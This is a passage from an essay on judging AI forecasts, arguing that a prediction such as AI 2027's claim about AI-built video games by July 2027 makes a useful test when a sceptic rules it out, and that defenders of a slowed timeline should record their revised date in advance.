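A more useful early test would be an event that the scenario predicts and a sceptic rules out. For example, *AI 2027* predicts that by July 2027 AI will be making video games of 2025 quality within a month, and *My AI Predictions for 2027* says this won't happen. If it does, a reader should become much more confident in the scenario, because someone who expected only ordinary progress would have found it very unlikely. If it doesn't, the scenario's defenders can answer that at 75% of the original pace the game isn't due until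 about April 2028. They could make that a real forecast by recording the later date now and naming who will judge the game.
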